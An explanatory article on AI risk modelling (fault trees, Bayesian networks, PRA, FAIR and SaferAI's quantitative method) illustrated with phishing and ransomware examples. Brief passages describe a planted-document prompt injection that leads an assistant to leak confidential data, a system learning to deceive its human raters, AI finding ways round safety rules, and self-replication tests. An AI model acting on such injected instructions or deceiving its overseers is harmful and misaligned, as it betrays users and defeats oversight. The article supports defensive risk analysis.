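# Risk modelling in AI safety: the field, its literature and its use in frontier model evaluation

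## What is a risk model of AI?

Risk modelling in AI safety is the practice of tracing, step by step, how a property of an AI system could lead to large-scale harm, and estimating how likely each path is and how severe the harm would be. Its methods come mostly from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Researchers now use them to study risks from advanced AI, mainly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The practice also has some legal weight in Europe, where the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers who sign it to model such risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define these methods.

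The word "model" has two uses in this field. A risk model is an analysis of risk, and an AI model is the trained program being analysed. An AI system is that program together with its tools and interface. Most risk models cover AI systems, because the danger depends partly on what people have connected the program to.

### Three questions and a definition

The usual starting point is a paper by two American risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be. Each thing that can go wrong fills one row of a table, with a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole table:

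R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death give the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick instead sorted the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, added up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. Plotting these sums gives a risk curve. The average damage is a single number, so it doesn't show the shape of the curve, including how likely catastrophes are.

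Two other points in the paper matter for AI. First, a probability expresses a state of knowledge. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Probabilities can therefore be used without accident records, though they then rest on judgement. Second, Kaplan and Garrick proposed an extra row, "other", for scenarios that nobody has thought of. This row has its own probability, but it is hard to fill in.

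They also separated risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an AI system's ability to write working malware. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. Harm is the damage that occurs in the world, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as the combination of scenario building and risk estimation, a definition that much current AI work follows. A risk scenario is a single ordered chain of events from a hazard to a harm. It specifies the hazard, the conditions that must already be in place, the events in between (including what people do), the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final damage. Estimation then attaches a likelihood and a severity to the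 scenario. Each quantity that must be estimated along the way, such as the number of attackers or the chance that a step succeeds, is called a parameter.

Estimates do not have to be numerical, but the risk analyst Paté-Cornell notes that a qualitative assessment generally describes a risk with adjectives, as "small" or as bigger than another. Numbers allow comparison and arithmetic, but putting an estimate in numbers does not make it more accurate. Touzet and colleagues warn against giving a figure extra weight because it looks precise.

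### From a test score to money lost

Phishing is sending messages that trick people into clicking a link, giving up a password or making a payment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested how well the AI systems of that year could do it. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and divided them at random into four groups. An ordinary scam email drew clicks from 12% of its group, and an email by human experts drew 54%. Messages that an AI system researched and wrote by itself also drew 54%, at a computing cost of about four cents each, and light human editing raised this to 56%. With about 25 people per group, the standard error on these higher rates is about 10 percentage points.

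The 54% is a capability score. To get from there to dollars takes at least two more parameters: the chance that a click brings in money, and the sum it brings in. Heiding and colleagues needed both for an economic calculation, and neither came from their experiment. For the sum they took an industry estimate of $136. For the chance they found no credible figure, so they borrowed one from marketing, the rate at which legitimate businesses turn clicks into sales: 2.35% at the median, 0.6% in the worst industry and 7.9% in the best. At the median, an AI-written email earns on average

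0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.72

It earns $0.44 at the low rate and $5.78 at the high rate. The score is the same in all three cases, so the thirteenfold difference comes from a parameter that nobody had measured.

Clicking a phishing link is also only one step towards a loss. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test inside a large organisation that counted each stage separately. Of 227 AI-written messages in one batch, recipients opened 150, clicked the link in 40 and entered data in 15. Security trainers have begun to make the same distinction. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports counting leaked credentials and reports by staff as well as clicks.

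Attackers must also want to use the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs cost about $16,120 to build, which a low-wage attacker would recover after 2,859 targets at the high conversion rate but only after 54,123 at the low one. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) write that lower costs, larger scale, ease of use and a better chance of evading defences drive adoption. AI-written phishing seemed to offer all of these, yet they saw little sign that criminals had taken it up. They suggest that writing the email may never have been the bottleneck. One industry count of phishing attacks dropped suddenly in 2023 after Freenom, a provider of free domain names, shut down its service, which suggests that attackers were limited by the supply of web addresses rather than by their writing. They also cite the security researcher Cormac Herley,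 who argued that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible reply. If Herley is right, testing how fluently a model writes is a poor way to measure the risk.

Their trend data end around 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year* reports that the security company Cofense caught one phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, up from one every 42 seconds in 2024. Cofense attributes the rise to AI, but it sells protection against phishing, and a count of intercepted emails cannot establish what caused the rise or how much money victims lost. Still, the claim that criminals have little use for AI-written email looks weaker than it did in early 2025, though the point about bottlenecks does not depend on that claim.

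Defences can also reduce what attackers earn. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet screen 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97.25% of them. If every inbox had a filter that good, the average takings of $1.72 would fall to about five cents, roughly what each message costs to make and send. Real attackers would rewrite their messages to get round the filter, so the true figure lies somewhere between five cents and $1.72, and it can't be worked out from a click rate.

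Targets matter as much. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, lists losses of $3 billion in 2025 from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the bureau's first figures for all AI-enabled fraud: 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. That is about $40,000 per complaint, almost three hundred times the $136 above, though the two figures describe different scenarios. Investment scams made up $632 million of the total, and people who lose large sums are probably more likely to complain.

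iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI attributed just over $30 million of the business email losses, about 1%, to AI, and said that its AI figures may be too low. Even these losses do not measure what AI added, because a gang that used AI to write a message might have written it by hand. A risk model has to compare the risk with AI assistance to the baseline risk, which is the risk that would exist without it. Uplift is the increase in a person's success, speed or reach that comes from AI assistance. Developers often ask a narrower question about marginal risk, which is how much one AI system adds to what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.

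### Threat models, evaluations, forecasts and safety cases

Several other kinds of analysis resemble risk models, and people sometimes present them as such. A threat model, for example, describes who or what could cause harm, by which route and against what target, usually without numbers. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes threat modelling as systematically mapping how various actors might use advanced AI to do harm. A developer can use a threat model to identify plausible attacks, but not to determine how much each one contributes to the total risk.

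A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. It can establish that the system writes emails people click on, but not how many of those people will lose money. Touzet and colleagues describe a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output is in units of likelihood and harm.

A forecaster may put the chance of an AI disaster this century at 1% or 10% without specifying how it would happen. Such a forecast can show how worried the forecaster is, but it doesn't identify which step to block. It is also hard to dispute. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Jan and Charbel mention a case in which estimates from experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) differed by two orders of magnitude, and they hope that risk models can help bring such views together. A risk model would at least let the two sides compare parameters and find where they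 differ, though they might still disagree.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Its author starts with that claim and looks for evidence to support it, whereas a risk modeller starts with a hazard and looks for ways it could lead to harm. A reader can use a safety case to judge whether a particular claim of safety holds up, but not whether its author has considered every path to harm. The evidence in a safety case can include a risk model.

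Analysts can use a risk model to rank scenarios and to calculate how much the total risk changes when one parameter changes, but people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The borrowed tools

Later models of AI risk draw on five older techniques. The 1975 US reactor safety study was the first to use two of them, the fault tree and the event tree, on a large scale.

A fault tree begins with an unwanted "top event" and works backwards to its causes through logic gates. An AND gate needs all the events below it, an OR gate at least one. Take as the top event that a phishing attack on a company ends in theft of its data. Under it sits an AND gate with two inputs: an attacker gets in through a deceived employee, and the security team misses the intrusion (C). The attacker gets in through an OR gate, if an employee types a password into a fake page (A) or opens an infected attachment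 (B). Let the probabilities, invented for illustration, be 0.05 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.40 for C, and let the three events be independent. Then

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.02) = 0.069

P(top event) = 0.069 × 0.40 = 0.0276, or about 2.8%

The smallest combinations of events that produce the top event, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are A with C and B with C. Because C belongs to both, halving its probability halves the risk, while halving the probability of B only lowers the risk from 2.8% to 2.4%. If an AI system writes better messages and doubles the probability of A to 0.10, the risk rises to 4.7%. It less than doubles because the attachment route has not changed.

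An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as the release of an AI model that can write convincing phishing messages. It branches on what happens next, such as whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect those attacks, and whether an attack reaches critical infrastructure. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, and the path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its branches, each conditional on the branches before it. Analysts often use a fault tree to work out the chance that a safeguard in the event tree fails.

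In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and record how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. Touzet and colleagues apply it to a training method that relies on human raters. The failure is that the system learns to deceive the raters, the cause is that training rewards answers that trick them, and the effect is harmful action later on. An extended version ranks failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Because FMEA considers failures one at a time, it can miss harm that occurs only when several failures combine.

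System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise from interactions between the parts of a system. The analyst draws the system as control loops, in which controllers give commands and receive feedback, and identifies when each command would be unsafe. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated policy checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, and the human override comes late. The method can reveal such combinations but does not give their probabilities.

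A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. It can repair a weakness in the fault tree above, which treated a deceived employee and a missed intrusion as unrelated. Suppose that a quarter of companies have weak security. In those, attackers get in 18% of the time and the security team misses 85% of intrusions; in the rest, the figures are 3.2% and 25%. The averages over all companies are still 6.9% and 40%, exactly as before. The probability of theft is now

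0.25 × 0.18 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.032 × 0.25 ≈ 0.044

or 4.4% instead of 2.8%, because the two failures tend to strike the same companies. The network also updates on evidence. News that an attacker has got into a company raises the probability that its security is weak from 25% to 65%. All this depends on the diagram, which is an assumption too: an analyst who had left out the difference between companies would have computed 2.8% again.

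## Which bodies of work make up the field?

The tools described so far came to AI from largely unrelated fields. In a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues list five research traditions behind AI risk modelling: probabilistic risk assessment, the analysis of catastrophic AI risk, the quantification of cyber risk, Bayesian and causal methods, and work on intolerable risk. They think none of the five is enough by itself.

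### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses fault trees and event trees to estimate how likely an accident is. It became more widely used after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues write that analysts had struggled to predict such a sequence with the older approach, which tested a reactor against a fixed list of accidents. Nuclear analysts now estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged, how likely the containment is to fail after that, and how the resulting radioactive release would affect people and land outside the plant.

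They can do this because they can analyse a reactor part by part. They know what each pump is for and roughly how often pumps of that type fail. A large language model has no comparable parts, because training fits billions of numbers to data without anyone assigning each one a function. People also use it for almost anything, so a list of its possible failures could go on indefinitely.

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) has tried to adapt PRA to these conditions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) likens the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". In its method, assessors work through a taxonomy of hazards and make a rough estimate for each, instead of studying one threat closely.

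The taxonomy has four top categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about a risky subject, such as biochemistry. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as unrestricted internet access. Impact domains are where the harm occurs, from a person's body to a power grid or an ecosystem. Four finer levels lie below these, down to individual hazards. The lowest entries are examples, and assessors have to add their own. They can draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. For example, it lists phishing as a way into a network. An assessor might adapt that entry to AI-written targeted phishing and file it under the system's knowledge of psychology.

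For each entry, the assessor imagines that aspect of the system at its highest plausible level, with everything else held fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. These harms can come from a system doing something unwanted well or something wanted badly. Ordinary accuracy tests catch many cases of bad performance, but a system that plans a fraud skilfully would pass them. Skill and poor performance can also combine to cause harm, as when a system plans well but understands side effects poorly.

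The assessor then traces the pathway in both directions. For example, an AI assistant might answer questions from a store of company documents and be able to add new ones. Working forwards, the assessor traces how an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and how the assistant stores it, retrieves it weeks later during a routine query, and forwards confidential data to an outsider. Working backwards from the leaked data, the assessor would ask how the assistant came to have permission to send anything outside the company, which is easy to overlook in the forward direction. Assessors also have a list of ways harm can spread between steps. For example, small diagnostic errors against one group of patients may accumulate, and if many hospitals buy similar AI models, the same patients are worse off at all of them.

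Wisakanto and colleagues estimate severity and likelihood in bands because they think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be false precision. Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood has nine. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10 within the period assessed, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. The eight levels above the lowest cover twelve orders of magnitude, so each spans a factor of about thirty on average. A lookup table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

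To find the right likelihood band, assessors split the scenario into steps. In simplified form, with the bar meaning "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

With invented values of 0.3, 0.02 and 0.01, the product is 0.00006, or about one in 17,000. If each value might be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction, which is a fair reason to use wide bands.

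The formula is also easy to misuse. Suppose the 2% is the chance that any one user tries to misuse the system, and a thousand people use it independently of one another. The capability either exists for all of them or for none, so the chance of at least one harmful outcome is

0.3 × [1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰⁰] ≈ 0.054

or 5.4%, about nine hundred times the first answer. Wisakanto and colleagues do tell assessors to allow for repeated opportunities and for steps that depend on one another, but neither appears in the formula. Nor does it have a term for accidents, or for a system that causes harm without anyone misusing it.

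The final report card gives the highest risk level found for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the highest estimate stands. This keeps a severe scenario from being hidden by an average, but one scenario at level 6 gives the same result as fifty. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve would distinguish the two cases because it adds up probabilities. A second table shows the number of scenarios at each severity and likelihood. In 2025 the tool was still an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues left for later studies the question of whether different assessors reach similar results.

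### Catastrophic AI risk

Other scenarios came from philosophers and computer scientists who argued that sufficiently capable AI could do irreversible harm on a new scale. Jackson and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) as foundations. Later authors, such as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside in 2023, described more concretely who might cause a catastrophe, with which capabilities and how.

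This literature gave risk modellers scenarios, such as loss of control, that they could not have drawn from accident records. But it contains few probabilities, and even the early fault trees of AI takeover had no numbers. Without probabilities, a government that can fund only one safeguard can't use these plausible scenarios to decide between protecting laboratories and protecting power grids.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that Slattery and colleagues compiled from the literature, can help a modeller find missed scenarios, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. An entry may name a danger such as AI-assisted fraud, but the modeller still has to specify the attacker, the target, the steps in between and the safeguards that might stop the attack. Many entries overlap, so the number of entries on a topic does not indicate how large the risk is.

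### Cyber risk in money

Companies and insurers have long wanted to express cyber risk in money. The best-developed method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), in which an analyst estimates how often attackers act against an organisation, how likely an attempt is to succeed (its "vulnerability"), and how much a success costs. Suppose a company faces 20 serious attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $500,000. These figures are invented. The expected loss is

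20 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $200,000 a year

That is an average of 0.4 successful attacks a year, so if they occur at random, about two years in three pass without a loss. To see the spread as well as the average, FAIR analysts give each factor a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values from those ranges at random many times.

Separating the factors helps in modelling AI risk because AI can affect each one differently. If cheap AI-written messages double the number of attempts to 40 and raise the success rate to 3%, the expected loss triples to $600,000. But FAIR offers no way to derive the 40 attempts or the 3% from an AI system's test results. Jackson and colleagues add that FAIR's designers had in mind human attackers with fairly stable habits, not AI systems that act by themselves or improve within months. Touzet and colleagues point out that human phishers also learn from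 their failed attempts, so a fixed success rate can understate the chance of an eventual breach.

They also warn that analysts often treat the factors as independent and assume that very large losses are very rare. The danger is clearest when many companies share a weakness. For example, a thousand companies like the one above might all use the same software supplier. If attacks strike them separately, about 400 succeed each year and the total loss stays close to $200 million. If every successful attack comes through the supplier and hits all thousand, most years cost nothing and a bad one costs at least $500 million. The average loss is the same in both cases, and an analyst looking at one company at a time would not see the difference.

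### Bayesian and causal methods

Bayesian networks can represent such shared causes. Judea Pearl, who formalised them, also worked out rules for predicting the effects of deliberately changing part of a system. These effects can differ from what one would expect after merely observing that part in the same state.

The companies in the earlier Bayesian example show why. On average they lost data with a probability of 4.4%, but for those with strong security, which missed only 25% of intrusions, the figure was 0.8%. Suppose a regulator makes every company install a detection system that brings missed intrusions down to 25%. It would be tempting to expect thefts to fall to 0.8% everywhere. But attackers still get into the weak companies 18% of the time, so the new average is

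0.25 × 0.18 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.032 × 0.25 ≈ 0.017

or 1.7%. Good detection in the strong companies went along with other good habits that the regulator did not install. Anyone who uses a risk model to choose safeguards needs this second kind of calculation.

Bayesian networks can require many probabilities. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 8 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. For AI risks, experts would have to estimate most of these, and they find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Modellers can add a separate set of variables for each time step, which requires even more probabilities, or model a single point in time and rebuild the network often.

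### Intolerable risk

The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition rather than management. A similar idea entered AI policy at the 2024 Seoul summit, where 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement and 16 developers signed safety commitments. Developers have since published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability at which they commit to act.

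Unlike the other traditions, this work provides a rule for when to stop, but its wording is vague. Many thresholds depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a system has crossed one. California's law SB 53 quantifies the harm as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. However, Jackson and colleagues summarise the law as concerning risks that could "plausibly" contribute to such an event, which does not specify what probability is too high.

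### What other industries do

Touzet and colleagues compare five older industries that have had to combine absolute requirements with estimates of probability. They distinguish probabilistic analysis from deterministic analysis, in which engineers check whether a system survives a specified severe event, however unlikely, and the result is a pass or a fail.

Nuclear regulators require both. An operator must show that emergency cooling would protect the core after a major coolant leak, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. PRA covers the many accidents not on the list. In civil aviation, an aircraft must still be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. Since 2013 an international standard has also required safety management systems, in which companies look for hazards and assess their likelihood and severity.

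Financial risk models rely mainly on probability. A bank whose one-day "value at risk" is $1 million at the 95% level expects to lose no more than that on 95 days out of 100. The figure doesn't show how much it could lose on the other five days, so banks can also calculate the average loss on those. Regulators add stress tests based on a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession.

Inspectors in the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certify a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, which excludes probability estimates. Engineers do use such estimates for new technology, and one group of researchers has estimated the chance of fires from lithium-ion batteries to help improve a design.

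Touzet and colleagues find that regulators in these industries often make risk modelling compulsory, usually under international standards, and that every industry combines deterministic and probabilistic analysis. They want the same combination for AI, and argue that for some harms the probability must be zero. They accept that nobody can guarantee this today, because developers cannot list every credible accident, AI systems can find ways round a safety rule, and nobody can test a catastrophic loss of control by letting one happen. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

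Their comparison supports combining deterministic and probabilistic methods better than it supports the claim that a deterministic guarantee reduces risk to zero. A reactor that passes the coolant test can still melt down in some other way, so the industry also estimates how often that would happen. Cybersecurity, the sector closest to AI misuse, fits this combined pattern least well. Its main deterministic tool in their account, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, does not guarantee safety. It rates the severity of software flaws and largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit them.

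### Who does the work

Few people build general methods. SaferAI, a non-profit where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has published a six-step method for quantitative risk models and a set of cyberattack models built with it. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity use Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold. CARMA produces the taxonomy and spreadsheet described above. The workshop paper compares SaferAI's and Berkeley's methods and presents them as the two leading proposals. The comparison is informative, but people from all three groups wrote the paper, so it is not an outside review.

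The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) publishes studies of particular threats, including Halstead and Righetti's 2025 paper on AI-enabled computer worms. Righetti has also combined historical studies, expert judgement and forecasts to turn capability test results into estimates of the probability of bioterrorism and the damage it would cause.

Other organisations mainly supply inputs to risk models. The Forecasting Research Institute collects probabilities from experts and superforecasters. It also runs ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by people and AI systems, though Jackson and colleagues note that such benchmarks have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people.

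The job of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of AI, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. Much of its output consists of measurements, such as the success rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on tasks like simplified self-replication, in which an AI system tries to copy itself to other computers. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment that found the AI model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. A modeller could use that finding to adjust the estimated chance that an attack step succeeds. The institute has also worked on safety cases, including evidence about how people will use a system and what harm could follow.

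Developers publish safety frameworks and capability test results. Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that public attempts to estimate AI risk, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly went no further than assessing capabilities. Developers also have commercial reasons to present their risks as small. Even so, some participants in the workshop wanted developers to build at least the baseline risk models, and outside evaluators to use independent information to challenge or extend the results.

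## How is a quantitative risk model built?

SaferAI's method comes closest to estimating risk in dollars. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into parameters, estimate the baseline risk, pick measurements of AI capability, estimate what AI adds to the risk, and combine the estimates into a distribution of yearly harm. They developed the steps on cyberattacks, measuring harm as economic damage. They expect the method to apply to weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, but don't claim this for diffuse harms such as job losses.

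### Choosing the scenarios

"AI-enabled cyberattack" covers too many different events to estimate at once. Murray and colleagues describe each attack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack), and they take the options from existing lists so that other teams can reproduce the choice. For actors, they use a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). They take targets from government lists of critical infrastructure, such as finance, health care and transport, and vectors from a study of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. Together the lists allow 560 combinations.

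Most of these have to be discarded. Murray and colleagues drop implausible ones (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded defence targets) and favour attacks that have been common in the past. They then look for scenarios in which AI should matter, because it gives attackers a skill they lacked, lets them do much more of something, or makes a previously impossible attack possible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the companion report on cyberattack, uses nine scenarios chosen after several rounds with four security experts.

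Murray and colleagues admit that this way of pruning is biased towards the past. It could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. They argue that their models look only 12 months ahead, and that such novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk in that time. They give no estimate to support this, and much can change in this field in a year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, the AI developer Anthropic had found a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself.

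### Splitting a scenario into parameters

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year:

H = N × A × P × D

N is the number of actors who try this attack, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the harm from each success. FAIR, the older method for cyber risk, can work with a single figure for the number of attempts. Splitting that figure into N and A separates two possible effects of AI, drawing in new attackers and letting existing ones work faster.

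P gets the most detail. The modeller works backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. Where all of k steps have to succeed, they go under an AND gate:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Where any one of several independent routes is enough, they go under an OR gate:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for attackers who must commit to one route. A thief might smuggle data out through covert network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure. If the routes succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, an OR gate gives 0.44, while a CHOICE gate gives 0.25 if half the attackers pick each route.

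Code that implements the method should use the AND formula above, because the general version that Murray and colleagues also print mishandles missing steps. It raises each pⱼ to the power xⱼ, where xⱼ is 1 if step j happened and 0 if it did not. A missing step therefore contributes a factor of 1, when it should make success impossible.

Deciding how finely to split an attack into steps is harder. Narrow questions are easier to answer, they match the narrow skills that benchmarks test, and they show which step holds attackers back. But an expert who is asked a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, can draw on everything they know about such attacks, including routes that nobody has written down. A modeller who lists the routes will miss some. Experts may also picture different attacks when estimating different steps, so that the combined result does not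 describe any attack that could happen. Each extra step also takes more of the experts' time.

Murray and colleagues therefore keep splitting only until an expert can estimate each piece and the pieces cover every way AI could make a difference. They also try to avoid:

- steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, because later estimates would then depend on which path it took;
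- steps that help the attacker but are not necessary for success;
- steps that fail for a reason already counted earlier (if antivirus software stops the malware from running, it should not stop it again at the next step);
- splits that add more error than they remove, typically where data exist for the whole step but not for its parts.

The last rule would apply if insurers knew how often gangs get into small firms but not how they do it. A single estimate based on the insurers' figure would then be better than three guesses about methods.

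### A worked example

Suppose criminal gangs break into medium-sized companies and hold their data to ransom. To succeed, a gang has to get into the network, gain administrator rights, and copy and encrypt the data. The input values below are invented.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 4 | 6 |
| Getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
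| Gaining administrator rights | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Copying and encrypting the data | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$24 million** | **$75.6 million** |

Without AI, the gangs make 50 × 4 = 200 attempts a year. Each succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, which gives 12 successes and $24 million in harm. With AI, they make 360 attempts, each succeeding with probability 0.105, which gives 37.8 successes and $75.6 million in harm.

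The harm rises 3.15-fold even though no parameter rises by more than half. Attempts increase by a factor of 360 ÷ 200 = 1.8 and the chance of success by a factor of 0.105 ÷ 0.06 = 1.75, and 1.8 × 1.75 = 3.15. In the companion report, Murray and colleagues call the first increase volume uplift and the second efficacy uplift. They also describe target uplift, a greater ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims. In this example, target uplift could raise D. If D were $3 million per success, the total harm would be $113.4 million.

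More attempts alone would add $19.2 million a year and a better success rate alone would add $18 million, but together they would add $51.6 million. The remaining $14.4 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. A police operation that brought attempts back down to 200 would therefore save $33.6 million a year, much more than the $19.2 million that the extra attempts would add alone.

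Any step can contain gates. For example, gangs might get into a network either by phishing, with probability 0.375, or through an unpatched software flaw, with probability 0.2. The OR gate gives 1 − 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the baseline value in the table. If AI raises the phishing probability to 0.5 and leaves the other unchanged, the probability of getting in rises to 0.6, which is an increase of only a fifth even though the phishing probability rose by a third.

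### What the baseline leaves out

For the baseline, Murray and colleagues start from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and have an expert in the field review every scenario. They tested this review once, by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewriting the reasons to match, and warning the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three. He suggested 60% for the chance that attackers get their code to run, which the team had raised from 50% to 85%, but said only that another estimate, raised from 70% to 90%, felt a little high. Because the test used only one reviewer, who had been warned, it can't show that reviewers reliably catch errors of that size.

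Baselines without AI will also become harder to find. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that as attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders can't see, fewer records will show what attacks look like without it.

The extra $51.6 million in the example is measured against a baseline without AI, so it is the risk added by AI as a whole rather than the marginal risk of a new system. If existing AI systems had already raised the harm to $70 million, a new system that raised it to $75.6 million would have a marginal risk of only $5.6 million. However, Jackson and colleagues warn in their Berkeley white paper on thresholds that developers who compare each system only with earlier AI may come to accept a risk that has grown intolerable by small steps. A modeller can avoid this by reporting the increase over both the baseline without AI and the risk from existing AI.

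### From test scores to parameters

Nobody can directly observe how much a new AI system would help a ransomware gang, so Murray and colleagues use key risk indicators, which are measurements that serve as indirect evidence for a parameter. They chose benchmarks as their indicators because anyone can run the same tasks cheaply on each new system. Uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system, would be more informative, but both are expensive, and their results apply to one AI model and soon go out of date.

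The team looks for benchmarks that researchers accept as meaningful, that include tasks relevant to the scenario, and that the best systems are still far from completing. For its cyber models, it used Cybench (a set of hacking-competition tasks) and BountyBench. The team also needs to rank the tasks by difficulty. Some benchmarks include a difficulty measure, such as the time the fastest human team needed. For the rest, an AI model scores the tasks one at a time, then sorts them from easiest to hardest and again from hardest to easiest, and the team combines the three rankings. Experts ranked the tasks by hand as a check, and their order was similar.

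Experts then consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate what the parameter would be if that were the hardest task the AI system could solve, where "solve" means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Interpolating between these estimates gives a curve. In the ransomware example, the experts might put the phishing probability at 0.45 for a system that can solve up to the second task and at 0.55 for one that can solve up to the third. A system halfway between them would get 0.5.

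Once the curve exists, a developer can read off a value for each new system without consulting the experts again. This depends on how well the ladder of task difficulty describes AI ability. A system that solves hard tasks but fails some easy ones has no clear place on it. Each parameter also relies on a single benchmark, even where the step requires several skills.

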